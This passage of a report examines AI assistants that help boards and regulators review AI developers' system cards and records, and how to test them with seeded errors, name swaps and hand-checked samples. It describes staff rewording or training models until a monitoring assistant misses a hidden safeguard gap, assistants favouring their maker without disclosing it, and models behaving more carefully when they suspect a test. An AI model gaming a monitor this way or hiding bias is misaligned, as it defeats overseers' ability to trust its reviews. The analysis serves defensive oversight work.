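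A rival's model may also make the same ordinary mistakes as the developer's model, in which case it adds little as a second reviewer, even if its maker is hostile to the developer.

A rival may also have a motive to exaggerate. Finke and Casper's partiality scores cannot rule this out, because they do not separate leniency toward the maker from harshness toward rivals. Staff can answer weak objections, but a board that brings 30 objections to management and withdraws 25 will get less attention the next time. Management could also dismiss a sound objection because it came from a rival's assistant, much as DeepSeek's model dismissed OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek partly because OpenAI is a direct competitor.

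The exposure of trade secrets may be the most serious practical problem. From utilisation records, for example, a competitor would learn a good deal about how efficiently the developer trains its models. A contract can forbid the supplier to keep or read what the overseer submits, but the developer would have to trust a rival to honour it. Management would probably refuse, with a legitimate reason. The problem doesn't arise with documents the developer has already published, so an overseer can use a competitor's assistant to review the public system card without asking anyone's permission, and review the confidential records with a model running on the overseer's own machines.

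None of the four suppliers loses money if its assistant misses a serious fault. The Institute for Law & AI objects to verifiers that developers choose and pay. The same objection would apply if management chose the board's assistant, since a supplier whose assistant was known for raising awkward questions would lose customers. An insurer that had to pay for a disaster would want faults found, so it might be a better judge of which assistant to use than the developer or its rivals.

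### Rewording a report until the objections stop

Whichever assistant an overseer picks, it matters whether the developer knows which one it is. If a board always uses the same commercial assistant, the developer's staff can run a draft report past it before the board sees the report. If the assistant flags a problem, they can fix it or reword the report until the assistant no longer flags it.

Suppose one paragraph of the report describes a safeguard in a way that hides a gap, and the assistant has a 10% chance of missing the gap in each rewording. Staff who try 20 versions have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding at least one in which the assistant misses it. The board then gives the report to the same assistant, which raises no objection to the paragraph because the staff chose a version in which it had already missed the gap.

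This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Staff would probably think of it as proofreading, and much of it would be useful, because the assistant would also find real contradictions for them to correct. But the board can't tell whether staff fixed a paragraph or only reworded it.

A developer who rewords a report until the assistant misses a problem may have succeeded only by luck, because models often give different answers to the same question. The board could catch many of these cases by running the assistant several times. But if the new wording itself misleads the assistant, it will probably do so every time. A developer could even train a model to write reports that the assistant approves. Wells and colleagues trained debaters that learned to exploit their judge's mistakes, and a model trained to win the assistant's approval might learn to do the same.

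The risk of rehearsal partly reverses the earlier ranking of suppliers. An open-weight model is the easiest to rehearse against, because the developer can download the same weights and secretly test a draft thousands of times. To rehearse against a competitor's commercial model, the developer would have to show that competitor its unpublished report. An assistant that a public body had adapted and kept private would be the hardest to game, as long as the weights stayed secret, and this may be the best reason for a regulator to adapt its own.

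A board can also ask management for the drafts that staff ran through an AI assistant and the objections the assistant raised. A developer that had mostly fixed real problems in response would have little reason to refuse. The board's own assistant could then compare the drafts with the final version and pick out the paragraphs where the wording changed but the facts did not, and directors could ask about those first.

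### When the chief executive asks AI instead of the board

Managers can also use AI to avoid bringing a problem to the board at all, which could weaken oversight even if every assistant worked well. Ferreira and Li (2026) built an economic model of this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, which they describe as the first formal analysis of how AI affects corporate boards. Their argument is theoretical and uses no data on real companies.

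The players are a company's shareholders, its board and its chief executive. The executive can work to find a business opportunity, such as an acquisition, which she then has to assess. She learns privately whether she can. If she cannot, she can ask the board, which gives good advice, or an AI system, which gives worse advice but which she can use without anyone else knowing. The board sees only whether she asked it for help. If she did, it learns that she could not assess the opportunity herself, and it may replace her.

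The shareholders choose how independent the board is. Independence here means the chance that the board turns out to be "tough" and replaces an executive who has shown she is weak. They also choose her bonus. If the board is too tough, she won't ask it for help, so the shareholders do best with a board that is somewhat friendly to her. In the version with AI, she asks the board only if:

(1 − η) × w + (1 − π) × B ≥ κ × w + B

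Here *w* is her bonus for a correct assessment and *B* is what keeping her job is worth to her. The chance that the board's advice works is 1 − η, the chance that the AI's advice works is κ, and π is the chance that the board is tough. The left side is what she expects if she asks the board, and the right side is what she expects if she asks the AI and keeps her job for certain. Rearranged, this becomes a limit on how tough the board can be:

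π ≤ (1 − η − κ) × w / B

A better AI means a larger κ and requires a friendlier board. In the April 2026 version's illustrative values, the board's advice works 60% of the time, the job is worth 0.048 to the executive, finding an opportunity costs her effort worth 0.02, and a correct assessment earns the company 1. Without AI, Ferreira and Li's formulas give a bonus of 0.04 and a 50% chance that the board is tough. If the executive can consult an AI that solves 20% of the problems she can't, the bonus falls to 0.033 and the chance of a tough board to 28%. If AI also improves her own judgment by 50% on the paper's scale, the chance falls to 23%.

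The executive does not gain from weaker oversight, because lower pay cancels out the benefit of a safer job. Shareholders lose when AI only replaces the board's advice, because they keep weak executives for longer. Shareholders gain when AI makes the executive more capable, even though oversight gets weaker in that case too.

Ferreira and Li then give the board AI too. If it makes the directors better advisers, the executive has more reason to consult them and the board can be tougher. In the example with the 20% AI, raising the board's success rate from 60% to 66% lifts the chance of a tough board from 28% to about 32%, still well below 50%. To undo the effect completely, AI would have to help directors substantially more than it helps the executive. Ferreira thinks that unlikely, because chief executives use AI every day and most independent directors work part-time.

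A result from Ferreira and Li also seems to contradict the case for giving overseers an assistant. In their model, AI lets the board discover, without the executive's help, some of what she knows. This changes nothing, because the shareholders have already set her pay and the board's friendliness so that she tells the board everything. They add that AI would make a difference if the board could get verifiable evidence that she had withheld something and could write her contract around it, but they rule that out because business opportunities are too varied to specify in advance. Incident logs and test records are much easier to specify, so an AI developer's board could plausibly get such evidence and write a contract around it. A chief executive's contract could say, for example, that she loses her bonus if the company fails to report a safety alert to the board within a week.

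The main results assume that the board gives better advice than the AI (1 − η > κ). Otherwise, the chief executive never asks the board for help, and a board gains no information by being friendly. On technical questions about a training run, directors without technical training almost certainly give worse advice than the company's own staff, and probably worse than a good AI assistant. They may well give better advice on how regulators will react, or on how much risk the public will accept. The model fits those questions best, and it implies that the chief executive may stop asking the board about them. On technical questions, a board should not rely on being asked, and needs a right to regular reports whether or not management wants its help.

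The model fits regulators less well, since they can demand documents and cannot dismiss anyone. But one part of it probably still applies. An official who punishes every problem a company volunteers will soon hear about fewer of them, and if the company has better AI, it can more easily handle problems quietly.

### The case for AI in governance

Those who favour using AI in governance argue that few people make the most important decisions. A handful of directors and officials oversee each frontier developer, so a modest improvement in their judgment could matter more than a large improvement in many other people's. Boards also have well-known weaknesses, which *The Board Monitoring Function* groups into constraints on time, information and board composition. An AI assistant could plausibly ease the first two, and could help somewhat with the third if the board lacks somebody who can read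 a technical report.

Supporters also argue that an AI adviser can be easier to trust than a human one because overseers can examine it more thoroughly. A board can test the same assistant on hundreds of documents and record everything it writes, which few human consultants would agree to. An assistant could also read a developer's confidential files and report only evidence of a violation, which might persuade a company to open records it would never show an outside person. Some supporters propose a ratchet, in which regulators let developers build more powerful systems only after the developers meet a demanding standard of oversight. Developers would then have a commercial reason to build better oversight tools, which regulators could use to set the next standard.

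Critics reply that AI creates new accountability problems while it solves old ones, as ECGI's *Rethinking Board Oversight* argues. Directors remain responsible for what the board decides, but they can't hold an AI assistant to account for missing something as they could an auditor. Overconfidence is also a danger, and the film-trivia experiments support the critics on this point. The ratchet is also circular, because developers would build the oversight tools.

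The supporters' best argument is that overseers can test an assistant, but testing has limits. Some supporters hope for systems that are reliable 99.99% of the time. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure. No board will do that, and if the assistant has a hidden bias, its failures will not be spread randomly over the tests anyway. A board can realistically find out whether an assistant catches most errors of a familiar kind, which is much less than the supporters hope for but more than most boards know about their human advisers.

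### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a false statement that someone plants in a document to test a reviewer. Researchers have done this with scientific papers, but apparently nobody has tried it with a system card.

An outside expert could plant 20 errors in a copy of last year's system card. For example, the expert might change the utilisation of the chips from 35% to 45% on a single page, so that it no longer agrees with the total number of operations, or change "two alerts" to "no alerts" in the summary but not in the incident table. The overseer gives the copy to the assistant without saying how many errors it contains, and the expert counts how many the assistant finds. The expert and the overseer should keep the altered copy separate from the real document.

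Suppose the assistant finds 17 of the 20, or 85%. With so few errors, its true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion *p* from *n* trials, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 0.85, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), this gives a range from about 64% to 95%. The assistant might miss one error in 20, or more than one in three. If it had found 85 errors out of 100, the range would be about 77% to 91%. With only 20 errors in the test, an assistant that finds 17 is not clearly better than one that finds 14.

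The result can also help an overseer guess how many real errors remain. If the assistant finds six real errors in this year's card and catches 85% of all errors, the card probably has about seven, so the assistant has missed one. If its true catch rate is 64%, the card probably has about nine, and it has missed three.

That estimate assumes that the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, which may not be true. Suppose 15 of the 20 planted errors were contradictions between two pages and five were misquoted sources, and the assistant found all the contradictions but only two of the misquotations. The total is still 17 of 20, but a board that looked only at the 85% would not know that the assistant is poor at checking sources. The assistants that reviewed astrophysics papers were also weakest on misreported sources.

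A seeded test gives even less evidence about faults that nobody thought to plant. An expert can easily plant a wrong number, but it takes much more skill to plant a test that was too weak or a safeguard that would fail against a cleverer model. There may also be no agreed answer to score against. The expert can plant some omissions, for example by deleting a dangerous-capability test from this year's card when the previous year's card included it, and giving the assistant both cards. That is worth doing because omissions are among the faults overseers have most reason to worry about.

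The expert should also count false alarms on an unaltered section of the card, because an assistant that flags every paragraph would find all 20 errors without being useful.

Seeded errors can also reveal whether an assistant tries less hard when it reviews its own maker. In a small exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. A board could plant the same kinds of error in its own company's card and in a competitor's, and see whether the company's assistant finds more in the competitor's. The cards would differ in other ways, so only a large gap would mean much. The assistant might also notice the test and be more careful than usual. Two Claude models suspected a test in some of the news-story experiments. Planting only a few errors in each of several documents would make the test harder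 to spot.

### Swapping the names

Researchers can measure favouritism more directly by asking the same question twice and changing only the company's name. Betley and colleagues did this with the investment question, and an overseer could do it with short passages before relying on an assistant. A contractor might take 50 paragraphs from published incident reports, put the overseen developer's name in one copy of each and a competitor's in the other, and ask the assistant how serious each incident was. The contractor should run each version several times, because single answers vary too much to show a small bias.

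Asking the assistant whether it was fair is no substitute for testing it. Betley and colleagues found that model names swayed the coding agents they used as graders, but their classifier found no mention of this in any of the 250 runs per agent on each set of questions. Finke and Casper suggest that developers train their models to disclose a conflict of interest, and Claude models already do so occasionally. A disclosure would remind a director to be careful, but the director still wouldn't know how large the bias was or which paragraph it affected.

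### Which other safeguards have been tested

Some evidence supports using assistants from several suppliers. Finke and Casper recommend that journalists and researchers working on political subjects use AI from more than one company, or no AI at all. Skepthical, which uses AI from three companies, did best on astrophysics papers, but its design differed from the other systems in several ways, so the mix of suppliers may not explain its success. Nobody has measured how much a second supplier adds in reviewing a system card. An overseer can find out with a simple test, by giving both assistants the same document seeded with errors and counting the errors that only the second one found.

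If the overseer chooses the model only after the developer has submitted its documents, staff can't tailor their report to a particular model. Nobody seems to have tested this approach. A regulator could keep a list of assistants that had passed a seeded test and draw one by lot on the day the documents arrive. A determined developer could rehearse against every assistant on the list, but satisfying all of them would be harder than satisfying one, unless they share the same blind spots. The overseer should also keep its instructions to the assistant private, so that staff can't rehearse with them.

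Overseers can require the assistant to quote and cite the exact passage behind every objection, and a simple program can then check that the quoted words appear on the cited page. This catches invented quotations, a known fault of current assistants. A person still has to read each passage, because the assistant may have misunderstood a real quotation. The check also doesn't catch what the assistant leaves out, so the overseer should ask for a citation on every claim in the report, including those the assistant considers sound.

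Direct access to records has had one serious test, the inquiry at OpenAI, which specialists carried out with the company's cooperation. Records are also harder to manipulate than a report, since staff would have to falsify an alert log to change what it contains, and few people would take that risk just to make a report read better.

The last safeguard is a person who checks a sample of the assistant's work by hand. An overseer learns more about missed errors by checking claims that the assistant approved than by checking its objections, though people tend to look at the objections because they are more interesting. If 5% of the approvals are wrong, a random sample of 60 will include at least one wrong approval about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60). If the checker finds none, the overseer can be fairly confident that fewer than one approval in 20 is wrong. The checker has to be able to recognise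 a wrong approval, and a director can't do that for many technical claims. A specialist the board pays directly could check 60 claims in a few days if the citations are good, but would need much longer if each claim meant searching a 186-page report.
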